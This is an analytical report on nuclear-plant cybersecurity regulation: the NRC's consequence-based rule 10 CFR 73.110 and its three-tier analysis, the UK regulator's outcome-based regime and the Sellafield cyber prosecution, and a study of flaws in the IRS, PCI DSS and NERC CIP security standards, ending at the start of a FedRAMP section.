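New reactors can follow a different cyber rule. In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, an optional set of licensing regulations aimed at advanced reactors, some of which are cooled by helium or molten salt instead of water. Congress had called for such a framework in a 2019 law. Developers can still use Part 50, which grants a construction permit first and an operating license later, or Part 52, which can combine the two. Part 53 took effect on April 29, 2026, and conventional water-cooled designs may use it too, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*.

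A Part 53 plant must run a cybersecurity program under either section 73.54 or a new rule, 10 CFR 73.110, and the developer chooses which. The new rule's title is *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. "Technology-inclusive" means the rule applies to any kind of reactor.

### Two consequences instead of a list of functions

Under section 73.54, a licensee starts with what a digital system does. Under section 73.110, it starts with what an attack could lead to, and only two outcomes count:

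1. The attack impairs digital functions that prevent a radioactive release large enough to expose people offsite to more than the NRC's dose limit for accidents.
2. The attack impairs digital functions that the plant needs to meet its physical security requirements.

In the older licensing regulations, the equivalent dose limit is 25 rem, about 40 times what an average American receives in a year.

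| Subject | Section 73.54 | Section 73.110 |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | High | Reasonable |
| Attacker | Design basis threat | Design basis threat |
| What the plant protects | Systems for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and their support systems | Assets whose compromise could cause either consequence |
| Strength of protection | The same goal for every protected system | In proportion to the potential consequences |
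| Defense in depth | Detect, respond, recover | Detect, delay, respond, recover |
| Protected functions | Attacks must not impair them | Attacks must not impair them |
| Analysis of which assets matter | Stays at the site, where inspectors may see it | Goes into the plan that the licensee submits |
| Program reviews | On the schedule for physical security, currently every 24 months | As often as the program's importance to safety requires |

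The change from "high" to "reasonable" assurance probably matters least, since neither phrase stands for a measured level of protection. The dose limit matters much more because engineers can calculate a dose, which gives a licensee a defensible reason to leave a device out. Section 73.54 provides no such basis. The limit also brings the new rule closer to the NRC's definition of a performance-based requirement.

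The NRC also sees the licensee's reasoning earlier, because a plan under section 73.110 must include the analysis itself. This is a sensible exchange, since a licensee that can exempt most of its equipment should have to show why before it starts operating.

### Three tiers of analysis

Regulatory Guide 5.96, the NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), describes one acceptable way to meet the rule. The licensee works through up to three tiers of analysis and can stop once it shows that an attack cannot cause either consequence. Michael Rowland of Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research center, was the lead author of the draft. In a presentation, Rowland, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Regulations, Design and Licensing*, described the attacker that an analyst should imagine at each tier:

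| Tier | Attacker | Defenses that count | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plant | Can change any digital information at will | The physics of the design, passive and analog equipment, physical barriers | Scenarios that cannot cause either consequence |
| 2. Function | Succeeds as soon as a route is open | Prohibitions and fixed barriers, such as a ban on wireless links or a one-way data diode | Scenarios whose routes are closed |
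| 3. System | A credible attacker, based on current intelligence | Detection, response and security controls | Nothing automatically; the plant must deal with every remaining scenario |

At tier 1, the licensee starts with its existing safety analysis. It considers whether a cyber attack could cause or worsen events such as a loss of coolant or an unwanted rise in power, or create accidents that the analysis did not cover. If a scenario could cause a large release, the licensee can change the design and repeat the analysis, or keep the design and go on to tier 2.

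This tier avoids a problem with the older rule, whose public text doesn't specify the cyber attacker's skill or resources. If a plant can withstand any command or false reading its computers could produce, nobody needs to know how skilled the attacker is. The work also costs least during design, when an engineer can add a pressure relief valve to a drawing instead of to a finished plant.

One gap in Tier 1 is that the licensee need not consider physical sabotage during the cyber attack, such as an explosion that destroys a passive cooling structure. Guards are supposed to prevent that, so leaving it out avoids analyzing the same threat twice. But the NRC included the second consequence partly because attackers might combine hacking with a raid. A plant that relies on one passive structure for both safety and its cyber exemption should probably analyze that combination anyway.

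At tier 2 the analyst considers four attack routes: physical access, wired networks, wireless networks and portable media. The supply chain is covered separately. A measure counts only if it works without any action by staff or a digital system, so a data diode qualifies but an alarm doesn't.

At tier 3, alarms count, and the licensee writes out each remaining attack step by step to work out whether staff would detect and stop the attacker in time. The licensee should use these attack sequences to develop tests, and give the NRC the procedures and results on request. This comes closer to a cyber exercise than the three-way choice in the older guidance, which a plant can satisfy on paper. However, the licensee sets its own time limits. The guide also calls for covering only credible attacks derived from publicly disclosed ones, so a plant could pass its own tests and still be unprepared for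 a new method.

### One attack on a gas-cooled reactor

In an appendix, the NRC analyzes a cyber attack on a helium-cooled reactor. A fan called a circulator pushes helium through the core, and a controller sets its speed using readings such as steam temperature. The attacker makes the steam appear colder than it is. The controller speeds up the circulator to carry more heat to the steam generator, and the extra helium flow cools the fuel. Cooler fuel reacts faster, so the reactor's power rises.

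The NRC suggests limiting how quickly the circulator can change speed. This gives operators or other equipment time to act, but it doesn't stop the attack, so the analysis continues to tier 2.

Suppose instead that a passive safety feature does limit the harm. As the power rises, the fuel again heats up and the reaction slows. If the attacker then stops the circulator, heat escapes through the reactor's walls without any pump. The fuel never gets hot enough to damage the ceramic coatings that hold the radioactive material in. The attacker might wreck the steam generator and close the plant for a year, but the offsite dose would stay below the limit. If calculations confirm this for every false reading and command the attacker could send, the scenario ends at tier 1.

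If all the accident scenarios end this way, the circulator's controller no longer needs account lockout, weekly malware scans or intrusion monitoring to satisfy the NRC. The owner might still want them to protect an expensive machine. If an attack could not cause the second consequence either, the plant's program would shrink to five duties:

- analyze any change to an asset before making it
- train employees and contractors
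- evaluate and manage cyber risks
- review the cyber security plan for necessary changes
- keep records of the plan

The licensee should also monitor the design features that protect the plant, provide evidence that they work, such as modeling or tests, and control risks in their supply chain. Supply-chain controls matter even for equipment without software. For example, if someone tampered with a digital calibration tool at its supplier, technicians could unknowingly set an analog safety device incorrectly. The guide is inconsistent about whether these measures belong in such a plant's plan. One passage limits the plan to documenting the plant's risk analysis, while another says the plan should include supply-chain controls.

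Most plants will probably still have more than five duties because of the second consequence. If a plant relies on digital cameras, alarms or gates, an attacker who disables them could help intruders reach the fuel, however well the reactor cools itself. Those systems still need analysis at tier 2 and perhaps tier 3. Suppose the plant has 500 digital devices, 50 of which serve physical security. Applying all 147 controls in the NRC's older guide to every device would require 73,500 decisions. If tier 1 removes the other 450 devices, at most 7,350 decisions remain, and tier 2 may remove more.

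Existing plants also sort devices by consequence, but they do it one device or group at a time and keep some baseline protection on each. Under section 73.110, one finding about the reactor's physics can exempt hundreds of devices together. This saves much more work, but it also makes a mistake much more serious, because if the finding is wrong, the plant may have no detection or response measures on equipment that needs them. The NRC should therefore check tier 1 analyses more carefully than anything else in the plan.

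The appendix also shows what tier 2 can and can't remove. In this scenario, the attacker waits for a small helium leak and then tries to disable the systems that respond to it. The equipment that shuts down the reactor is in a locked compartment, has no wireless connection and sits behind a data diode, so the analyst can assume that shutdown will work. The forced cooling system needs two-way communication, which rules out a diode, so it goes on to tier 3.

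### Where the control catalog returns

The guide still relies on a control catalog, mainly at tier 3. A licensee can take its controls from the NRC's older guide, the industry template NEI 08-09, NIST SP 800-53 or an international standard. It can also write its own catalog, but must show that this catalog protects at least as well as the older guide. The NRC points to the same list as a source of supply-chain controls, which a plant needs even if its analysis ends at tier 1.

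For each system that reaches tier 3, the licensee fills in a form that covers every control. It records whether the attack scenarios show a need for the control and how it will apply it, or why it won't. How much freedom it has depends on the system:

| Rank of system | Controls | If the licensee leaves one out |
|---|---|---|
| Most critical | Those needed to protect against all routes of attack | It must document the reason and show that an alternative protects equally well |
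| Least critical | A justified selection, always including controls for detection and delay | It must document the reason and the alternative, without further analysis |
| Noncritical | Optional | It need not document an alternative |

The main improvement is that the licensee selects controls by working through attack scenarios. Under the older guidance, the licensee starts with a list of controls and has to justify each omission. The new guide should make it much easier to reject a control that plays no role in any attack scenario, although the most critical systems still require considerable paperwork.

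The NRC's template for the plan partly undoes this. It contains a general commitment to implement the technical, operational and management controls in the older guide, followed by a passage that allows grading. Since an approved plan binds the plant, a developer that copies both passages could end up arguing with an inspector about which one governs. The NRC could fix this by limiting the commitment to the controls the analysis selects.

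The new guide also restores two parts of the federal method that the NRC had removed for existing plants. It includes the likelihood of an event in risk analysis, and it lists retaining a risk as one option for dealing with it. It treats likelihood qualitatively, mostly as a matter of how much harder a control would make an attack.

Rowland and colleagues describe the approach at existing plants as a prescriptive "check-list", although the NRC calls the rule behind it performance-based. Regulatory Guide 5.96 could lead to the same gap between rule and practice if developers find it easier to fill in the form than to make an argument based on physics.

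### The abandoned rule for fuel facilities

The NRC first tried to write a consequence-based cyber rule for facilities that process uranium and make reactor fuel. In March 2015 the commissioners told their staff to write one with a "graded, consequence based approach" to protection, according to the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Cyber Security*. They gave the rule high priority and wanted it finished quickly, as an NRC environmental assessment records.

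The draft, section 73.53, was the NRC's *Requirements for cyber security at nuclear fuel cycle facilities*. It defined several "consequences of concern", including:

- a radiation dose of at least 25 rem to anyone
- an intake of at least 30 milligrams of soluble uranium by someone outside the controlled area
- a chemical exposure that could cause serious, lasting harm
- theft of certain nuclear material
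- loss of classified information

A device was "vital", and needed controls, only if nothing else that was safe from cyber attack could prevent the consequence. For example, if a mechanical valve would stop a chemical release whatever the computer did, the computer would not be vital to preventing it.

The draft also separated attacks that directly cause harm from attacks that disable a protection the facility will need later. Regulatory Guide 5.96 makes a similar distinction, explaining that a direct attack may leave little time to respond, so prevention is more important. If harm also requires a later event, such as a pipe break, staff may be able to find the compromised device before that event occurs. The NRC probably reused its earlier work, since the new guide also describes controls as "performance specifications", a phrase from the draft.

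The rule was never adopted. In October 2017 the NRC's executive director for operations asked the commissioners for permission to publish it for public comment (McCree, 2017, *Proposed Rule*). One commissioner, Baran, voted in May 2018, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2017 Commission Papers*. The rule was supposed to be urgent, but it stayed with the commissioners for almost eight years, until the Commission let the staff withdraw the paper in July 2025. Safford, the Commission's secretary, conveyed the decision, which also asked the staff to recommend what to do next as part of their work on two executive orders, one on deregulation and one on reforming the NRC. The consequence-based approach instead became law for power plants that nobody has built yet.

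### Modernizing Security Requirements

The second of those orders, Executive Order 14300, also led to the June 2026 proposal that would cut drills and drop the minimum number of guards. The order, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Section 5(g) called for reactor security rules that "reduce unnecessary burdens" and respond to "credible risks". The proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, is 253 pages long, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes*.

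Much of the proposal has little to do with computers. The NRC would allow saliva samples for all drug tests, simplify security rules for stored spent fuel, and extend the interval between some audits of staff vetting. It would also let people view sensitive security information on networked computers, not just on standalone machines as it does now. Fifteen draft guides accompany the proposal.

The NRC expects the package to save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. That is about $45 million to $52 million a year, almost all of it for the industry. Even if the 55 operating plants received all of the savings, each would save less than $1 million a year. These figures cover the whole package, so they are weak evidence of what the cyber changes are worth.

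Besides cutting about 19 percent of the cybersecurity controls in its older guide, the NRC would let new applicants under Parts 50 and 52 choose between sections 73.54 and 73.110, as Part 53 applicants already can. Operating plants would stay under section 73.54, which is understandable because they have already built their programs and can't easily redesign their reactors. But a few might have equipment that could pass a tier 1 analysis.

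The NRC's draft guide for this change, DG-5103, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), would extend Regulatory Guide 5.96 to the two older licensing routes and keep the three tiers. It would still refer developers to the control lists in the older guide.

The NRC had planned to publish the final rule on November 23, 2026, 18 months after the president signed the order, according to a schedule compiled by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). But the proposal came out four months late. NRC staff explained it at a public meeting on July 13, which Nuclear News covered in *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026). Four days later the agency released its *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). It had apparently not issued the final rule by early December. If issued,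 the rule would take effect 30 days after publication, and licensees would have 180 days to comply.

### Arguments over the new approach

Supporters of the consequence-based approach argue that reactors differ too much for one level of protection to suit them all. A small reactor that cools itself poses less danger than a large one that needs pumps, so giving both the same controls wastes money on the small one. Rowland and colleagues add that designers who consider safety and cybersecurity together can avoid "bolt-on" security, which is less effective and may force a redesign. They also expect the approach to allow wireless equipment and remote operation, which existing plants largely avoid.

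That last benefit could undermine the case for fewer controls. In *Cybersecurity Enhancements*, the NRC warned that remote access and autonomous operation could jeopardize defenses that depend on a secure perimeter. A remotely operated reactor might still pass tier 1 because of its physics. If it doesn't, it would probably need more controls than an isolated plant of the same design.

The most serious objection concerns the dose limit. The proposal would also change the goal of physical security, from preventing significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel to preventing a release above the dose limit. Edwin Lyman of UCS argued that this would make it acceptable for terrorists to cause disasters "worse than what occurred at Three Mile Island". In that 1979 accident about half the core melted, but the doses offsite were far below 25 rem. Lyman was criticizing the change to physical security,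 but section 73.110 uses the same kind of limit. A cyber attack that melted a core inside an intact containment might not count as a consequence under it. (UCS did welcome one part of the proposal, which strengthens protection against theft of certain nuclear fuels.)

The NRC has a good reason for using dose, since "core damage" doesn't mean much in a reactor whose fuel is already molten. But in a water-cooled reactor, preventing core damage stops an accident while the containment is still available as a backup. A plant that only has to stay under the dose limit can count the containment as its main defense. The NRC could keep core damage as an additional limit for designs where it makes sense, and use dose alone for the rest.

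Small developers with few security specialists, however, might prefer a list that tells them what to do to defending their own analysis. There is little public evidence of what they want. Their license applications will provide some, because any developer that prefers the list can choose section 73.54.

However, a list of controls is a less reliable way to tell when the work is done than it looks. In two cycles of inspections since 2022, inspectors found hundreds of deficiencies at plants that mostly follow one, according to the NRC OIG. Section 73.110 instead lets a developer finish by showing that no attack can cause either consequence. A developer with a strongly passive design has to do much of that analysis for its safety case anyway, so it would probably choose the new rule. A company building a conventional water-cooled reactor would save less work and might reasonably stay with the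 list.

Uncertainty about inspections may also push developers toward the list for now. The NRC plans to inspect new reactors' cyber programs before and after they load fuel, but its slides list both inspection procedures as "future". Until the agency publishes them, a developer that chooses section 73.110 cannot be sure what evidence will satisfy an inspector.

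## Britain's outcome-based nuclear security regime and the Sellafield prosecution

Since 2017, British nuclear operators have had to make their own case to inspectors that their security is good enough, which is roughly what section 73.110 now requires for new reactors in the United States. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety and civil nuclear security in the UK, introduced this approach to replace a more prescriptive one. In 2024 it brought its first prosecution under UK nuclear security regulations. The defendant was the state-owned company that runs Sellafield, a large nuclear waste site in north-west England, and all three charges concerned cybersecurity.

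### From model standards to principles

Under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, a civil nuclear site needs an ONR-approved security plan, and a company can be prosecuted for failing to follow it. Approved plans bind American nuclear plants in a similar way. Until 2017 the main guidance was *National Objectives, Requirements and Model Standards* (NORMS), which specified security arrangements for sites, staff, information and transport. Lancaster University's *Independent Review of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's Security Assessment Principles* describes this prescriptive approach as essentially a checklist.

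ONR replaced NORMS with its Security Assessment Principles in March 2017. The foreword to the revised edition, *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022), explains why. British nuclear safety regulation was already non-prescriptive, and ONR wanted security to work the same way, with operators clearly responsible for the result and free to adapt as threats changed. ONR considered this possible because operators had become much better at managing security since 2003. That improvement is the most important reason, because a company that can't manage its own security gains little from the freedom to design it.

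The change affected 299 businesses, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *New internal guidance* (2017), a review of the government's cost estimates. ONR expected them to spend about £210,000 reading the new guidance and £680,000 rewriting their plans. It didn't put a figure on the savings from cheaper security measures. The guidance had 92 pages of principles, 40 pages of annexes and 32 technical guides totaling 526 pages. The technical guides are mainly for inspectors, who need more help judging an argument than checking off a list.

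ONR (2023) calls the principles the world's first outcome-focused framework for nuclear security, although the NRC had already called its own cyber rule performance-based.

### How the principles state a cyber outcome

The main cyber principle is very general. Operators must maintain effective arrangements, both technical and procedural, to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of sensitive nuclear information and technology. To turn this into something specific, an operator goes through four steps:

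1. It sorts its information and technology into categories by the harm that a compromise would do.
2. It looks up the security outcome that ONR's tables require for each category.
3. It designs a system of protection to achieve that outcome, including ways to detect an attack, respond to it and recover.
4. It reviews the system regularly, using risk and vulnerability assessments, to confirm that it still works.

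The tables also describe an "indicative posture" for each outcome, the typical qualities of a system that would achieve it. An operator can choose a different design if it demonstrates "with confidence" that the design achieves the outcome.

ONR withholds the tables from the public, so outsiders can't tell whether a cyber outcome is something measurable, such as a maximum time to detect an intruder, or another phrase like "high assurance". If it is only a phrase, the British regime is closer to section 73.54 than it is reputed to be.

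Operators must design, evaluate and test their defenses against Britain's design basis threat, which the government reviews every year and revises every three years. ONR also expects them to gather current intelligence about attackers, in proportion to the threats they face. This should help keep defenses up to date between revisions.

British operators have more freedom than American ones in how they deal with risk. They can reduce a cyber risk to an "acceptable level", whereas the NRC's older guidance doesn't let a plant manager accept a remaining risk. ONR also tells its inspectors to put the overall balance of security ahead of satisfying each principle. Under the NRC's guide, a weak listed control can lower the standard for its replacement. The British regime avoids this because an unusual design has to achieve the same outcome as the usual approach.

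Some parts of the regime are still prescriptive. Government rules set how operators vet their staff, and operators should build important security equipment to recognized codes and standards. Prescription makes sense for vetting, since each site has little reason to invent its own background check.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

An operator's plan has to support each security claim with an argument, and that argument with evidence. Suppose a company claims that an intruder in its office network cannot alter the readings from a waste tank. It might argue that data can flow out of the tank's monitoring system but not into it from the network, and that staff scan every memory stick before using it there. The evidence might be a network diagram, the scanning records and a report from outside testers who tried to reach the system and failed.

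An inspector can challenge any part of this, since the diagram may be out of date, the argument may leave out a supplier's maintenance laptop, or the testers may have tried only one of two connections. ONR also warns against using a plan to justify decisions the company has already made.

Inspectors sample plans rather than examining every one in full, and how much they sample depends partly on their confidence in the company's leadership and its process for writing plans. This saves effort at well-run sites, but if a company gives ONR false assurances, inspectors may look less closely at a site that needs more attention.

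### The Sellafield charges

Sellafield stores more radioactive waste than any other nuclear site in the world, along with a very large stock of plutonium. ONR told Sellafield Ltd on March 28, 2024 that it would prosecute, according to IOM3's *Sellafield Ltd pleads guilty to cyber security offences*. The case covered 2019 to 2023. The company pleaded guilty to all three charges in June, and its lawyers told the court that it had cybersecurity systems but had not sufficiently followed them for a time, Computer Weekly reported.

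Each charge was for failing to comply with the approved security plan. ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024) gives the wording, summarized here with what a prosecutor would have to show:

| Date in the charge | What the company failed to do | What a prosecutor would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| On and before March 19, 2021 | Arrange annual health checks of its operational technology by an authorized tester | That no authorized tester did the check |
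| On and before March 1, 2022 | Arrange the same checks of its information technology | That no authorized tester did the check |
| On or before March 18, 2023 | Ensure adequate protection of sensitive nuclear information on its IT network | That the protection was not good enough |

Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. A "health check" is a security test in which specialists look for ways into a system. The testers had to belong to CHECK, a scheme through which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre approves firms for this work.

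IENE's *UK Nuclear Waste Site Failed to Heed Warnings Over Cyber Risks* (2024), a reposted Financial Times report, gives both sides' arguments at a hearing in August. The prosecution said that independent testers working at ONR's request in late 2022 had found weaknesses that could let hackers into the network, and that some systems were outdated. It also said that in April 2022 a subcontractor had emailed himself 4,000 documents, 13 of them classified "official sensitive", without setting off any alert. The company answered that most of these were the man's personal files and that no official sensitive information had been lost.

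In October 2024 the Chief Magistrate, Paul Goldspring, fined the company £332,500 and ordered it to pay £53,253.20 in costs. He placed its culpability at the high end of "medium". He called the failings serious but attributed them to the sector's difficulty in recruiting qualified staff, according to Martin, in *Sellafield, UK's largest nuclear site, fined £330,000 for cybersecurity failings*.

The law allows an unlimited fine, and ONR did not ask for a particular amount. The fine was smaller than the £400,000 Sellafield had paid a year earlier for a health and safety breach. On its own it was probably a weak deterrent, since a state-owned company pays its fines with public money. The criminal conviction and publicity may have mattered more. After the sentence, the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, wrote to the public body that owns the company to seek assurances, as the BBC's *Sellafield fined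 for cyber security breaches* reported.

### Whether anyone broke in

The Guardian had reported that hacking groups linked to China and Russia had compromised Sellafield's systems. The company and the British government denied it, and the charges did not allege an intrusion. ONR said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses it identified.

That statement doesn't rule out an intrusion. The company had skipped security tests, and its monitoring had missed thousands of documents leaving by email, so it might also have missed a careful intruder. But nothing in the court case supports the newspaper's report either.

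An attack could have done serious harm even if, as the company's lawyer, Paul Greaney, told the court, an attacker who took over the systems could not cause a catastrophe. In 2023 an ONR inspector noted that a successful ransomware attack could disrupt work to make the site's most hazardous waste safe, and that restoring normal IT operations might take up to 18 months. The company had recognized that a phishing email or a malicious insider could lead to the loss of important data.

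Greaney's argument would be stronger under section 73.110, which covers a narrower list of consequences. British regulations protect sensitive nuclear information in its own right, so the lack of a radiological threat could make the offense less serious but not excuse it.

### Enforcing a promise to test

Two of the three offenses arose because the company had promised in its plan to have an approved tester carry out an annual test and had not arranged it. ONR didn't need to prove that the network was insecure or that an attacker could have reached anything important. Although the regime is outcome-based, ONR enforced it largely through this specific promise.

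The third offense is closer to an outcome, because "adequate protection" depends on how well the defenses work. The 2022 test results gave ONR strong evidence for it, but the company pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide at trial how much protection is adequate. A company that fought such a charge could bring its own experts to argue that its defenses were good enough, but it would have much more trouble arguing that a missing test had taken place.

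This gives operators a reason to write vague plans, since a company that promises only to "test its systems appropriately" is harder to prosecute. ONR can prevent this by approving only plans that name each test, its deadline and who may carry it out. Requiring the company to fix serious findings by a set date would also help, because otherwise it could pay for a test every year and ignore the results.

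The annual tests that Sellafield failed to carry out would have been especially useful, because without them neither the company nor ONR had current evidence that the site's safeguards worked together. Testers found ways into the network in late 2022, and some of these might have been found a year or more earlier if Sellafield had kept to its plan.

ONR could have acted sooner too. According to Martin, the company had assured ONR that it was carrying out the annual checks when it was not. An inspector could have found this out by asking for the tester's report. The date in the first charge is March 2021, three years before ONR announced the prosecution, and ONR had been raising problems with the company's cybersecurity for years.

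### Cybersecurity since the fine

ONR places each site at one of three levels of regulatory attention: routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. After the prosecution, it returned Sellafield's physical security to routine attention but kept cybersecurity at the highest level, Computer Weekly reported. In November 2025, more than a year after the fine and more than two years after the period covered by the charges, ONR assessed the company against seven outcomes it had expected the company to achieve. It saw good progress and lowered the level for cybersecurity to enhanced, according to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). ONR and the company agreed on five more outcomes for the company to deliver over the next two years before it can return to routine attention.

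Inspectors still check the site against specific parts of its approved plan. For ONR's *Sellafield inspection ID 53814* (2026), they sampled records, interviewed staff and visited control points to examine the security and emergency arrangements under section 2.10. They found nothing that needed immediate action.

ONR's *Satisfactory performance in UK nuclear industry reports regulator* (2025) said that closer inspection had improved ONR's understanding of how well operators across the industry handle cybersecurity, which would stay a priority for another year. By July 2026 ONR was reporting progress. These are the regulator's own general judgments, without results that an outsider could compare from year to year.

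The security principles have changed little. ONR (2022) announced a revised edition that kept the outcome-based approach, and an independent review of the principles followed in 2022 and 2023. ONR has since proposed a larger change to its separate principles for nuclear safety, in *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

### What the regulator has to know

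An inspector who judges an outcome has to understand how the site works, how an attacker might get in and whether the company's evidence supports its claims. Unusual designs take the most work, and ONR accepts that it may have to examine them in greater depth. The value of letting operators innovate therefore depends on how well ONR's inspectors can distinguish good ideas from bad ones, including bad ones that consultants have presented well.

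Another difficulty is that two inspectors can read the same argument and reach different conclusions. ONR's long technical guides are partly meant to prevent this. A list of controls doesn't fully solve the problem either, since auditors found inconsistent interpretations at the NRC.

People with these skills are scarce. ONR made its own capacity and capability the first of its four priorities for 2025/26 and describes the sector's skills shortage as a continuing challenge. The judge blamed the same kind of shortage for Sellafield's failings. Operators and the regulator probably compete for many of the same specialists, so an outcome-based regime may be hardest to supervise when companies most need supervision.

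Smaller companies have trouble with open-ended requirements too. ONR's July 2025 *Guide for smaller dutyholders to the application of the Security Assessment Principles* gives them questions to work through when they write their plans. This brings back some of the structure of a checklist, which is reasonable for a company that handles a few sensitive documents and has no security department.

Outside testers can supply some of the expertise that a regulator lacks. ONR could ask for an independent test to find the weaknesses at Sellafield instead of using its own hackers. It still needed staff who could tell whether the testers had attacked the right systems and whether the company had fixed what they found, but that is easier than judging the security of a whole network from a written argument.

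## Compliance standards outside nuclear power: an audit of three, and the FedRAMP reform

ONR prosecuted Sellafield Ltd for not following its own plan. But an organization can do everything on a regulator's list and still be easy to attack. For *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) read three American security standards line by line, looking for requirements that would produce weak security if carried out exactly as written.

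### Three standards, followed to the letter

| Standard | Who must follow it | Controls | Problems found | Extremely high or high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | Agencies that receive federal tax data | 309 | 81 | 15 |
| PCI DSS, version 3.2 | Businesses that handle payment cards | 851 | 46 | 8 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | Operators of the bulk power grid | 79 | 21 | 5 |

Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, each read the tax standard independently, and smaller groups of them then read the other two. They recorded the exact wording behind each problem and dropped any problem they could not all agree on. They rated how often each of the remaining 148 problems would cause trouble and how much damage it would do, then combined the two ratings into a risk level. The risk was extremely high or high for 28 problems, moderate for 60 and low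 for 60. The researchers' agreement on what counted as a problem was good, at about 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the card and grid standards, most problems came from processes with a missing step or detail. In the tax standard, 37 of the 81 problems would create the conditions for a data breach.

About half of the tax standard's problems were in a section that the IRS had copied from older versions of NIST SP 800-53, the catalog behind the NRC's guide. It still made passwords expire at fixed intervals, which encourages people to write the new ones down near their desks. An agency writing its own rules might have chosen something safer. NIST had updated the catalog twice since the IRS copied it, so the problem is partly that the IRS didn't update its copy.

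Stevens and colleagues considered the grid standard the strongest of the three. It had the fewest problems, but it is also by far the shortest. It had 27 problems per 100 controls, about the same as the tax standard's 26 and five times the card standard's rate. These rates don't mean much either, because one standard may use ten controls for a duty that another covers in one.

### A test without a deadline and logs that run out

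The card standard requires businesses to correct weaknesses found in a penetration test, an attack they arrange on their own systems. It doesn't set a deadline or specify who is responsible. An assessor told the researchers that businesses often put off the repairs, then assign one or two people to them full time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. If a test finds a way into the network in February and the audit is in December, the business could leave it open until November and still pass. Stevens and colleagues rated this a high risk and recommended a time limit based on how serious the weakness is.

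The grid standard requires companies to keep event logs for 90 days, but skilled intruders can stay in a network for years. If someone breaks in on January 1 and staff notice on July 1, the logs go back only to early April, so investigators may never learn how the intruder got in or what else they reached in the first three months.

An expert who had helped write many of the grid standards confirmed this problem and explained why companies accept it. Most devices on the grid can't store more log data, and owners don't want to add a central log server because it would be another machine that attackers could exploit and that could bring a fine. NERC fined Duke Energy $10 million for 127 violations between 2015 and 2018. The standard sets a low minimum, and its penalties discourage companies from going beyond it.

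### Expert checks and official replies

Four outside experts reviewed 49 of the problems, including most of the serious ones. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, called ten plausible and rejected three. They confirmed 35 of the 40 tax and card problems they reviewed, but only one of the nine grid problems. The expert who reviewed the grid problems called seven of the others plausible and noted that other documents in the same family of standards cover some of the gaps.

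Officials in New York City's cyber command made two of the rejections because the city already does more than the tax standard requires. For instance, the city encrypts entire tax records, so the standard's failure to protect the names of a taxpayer's spouse and children didn't matter there. Another agency might do only what the standard requires and leave those names unprotected.

The researchers had trouble finding anyone to report the problems to. They contacted the IRS nine times over three months and received only automatic replies. Organizations that catalog software flaws said that flaws in a standard were outside their scope. The card industry's council was more responsive and had already changed its draft of the next version to cover a business's whole network, where the old version covered only the part that holds card data. The grid expert promised to raise the findings in future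 working groups, but the next update was years away. NIST offered to consider the findings in later revisions.

The study has limits. The researchers judged the wording of standards and did not count breaches or compare compliant organizations with others, so a standard with 46 problems may still prevent many attacks. They also read each standard without its companion documents, which was probably least fair to the grid standard. Their literal reading is easier to defend, since all four experts had seen auditors use these standards as line-by-line checklists. The risk ratings are less certain, because the tax and grid experts thought the problems less likely to cause harm than the researchers did, while the card expert thought them more severe. The versions they audited date from 2014 and 2016.

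### Whether compliance prevents breaches

Auditors certified the retailer Target as compliant with the card standard in September 2013, and it had a large data breach that November. That is a good reason not to treat a certificate as proof of security, but one case doesn't show whether compliant companies have fewer breaches on average.

The evidence for lists mostly concerns short lists of basic measures. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) cites earlier research in which organizations that followed basic practices, such as backing up data, were less likely to suffer attacks and breaches. The study itself breaks a set of past attacks into steps and works out where the controls in Cyber Essentials, a short British list, could have helped. It found that patching software mattered less than earlier evaluations had suggested. This method is useful for choosing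 controls, but it assumes they work properly, so it overestimates what they would block in practice.

*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) compared the records of 15 organizations in five sectors before and after they adopted sets of controls. All of them registered more of their devices, reduced the number of people with privileged access, and ended up logging activity on more than 80 percent of what they should. These are improvements in the controls themselves. The study also compared security incidents in the six months before and after, but this design cannot separate the effect of the controls from a quiet half-year or from the extra attention that comes with being studied.

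In a survey in *Prescriptive Zero Trust* (2025), organizations that had suffered a breach gave compliance monitoring and reporting a somewhat higher priority than those that had not (an average rank of 2.66 against 3.00, where 1 is the top), but gave automated compliance checks a lower one (3.20 against 2.77). Both correlations with breaches were about 0.15 in size, which would account for only 2 percent of the variation. *Prescriptive Zero Trust* interprets the higher priority for monitoring as a sign that monitoring prevents breaches, but breached companies may have started to care about it afterward. The survey also measured companies' priorities rather than their compliance.

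None of this establishes how much a long control list reduces breaches or losses. A better study could use the thresholds in the standards. Under the card standard, how often a merchant needs an audit depends on how many transactions it handles, so researchers could compare breaches at merchants just above and just below a cutoff, who should otherwise be similar. This would measure the effect of more frequent audits, but not of the control list as a whole.

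### FedRAMP 20x

The US government is changing how it uses its own control catalog, SP 800-53. Under FedRAMP's old route, a cloud company that wanted to sell to federal agencies wrote a System Security Plan describing how it met each required control. The 2023 baselines had 156 controls for low-impact systems, 323 for moderate and 410 for high, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*. FedRAMP (2025) reported that final approval took more than a year, sometimes almost two, and that only a little over 350 services were approved in 13 years.

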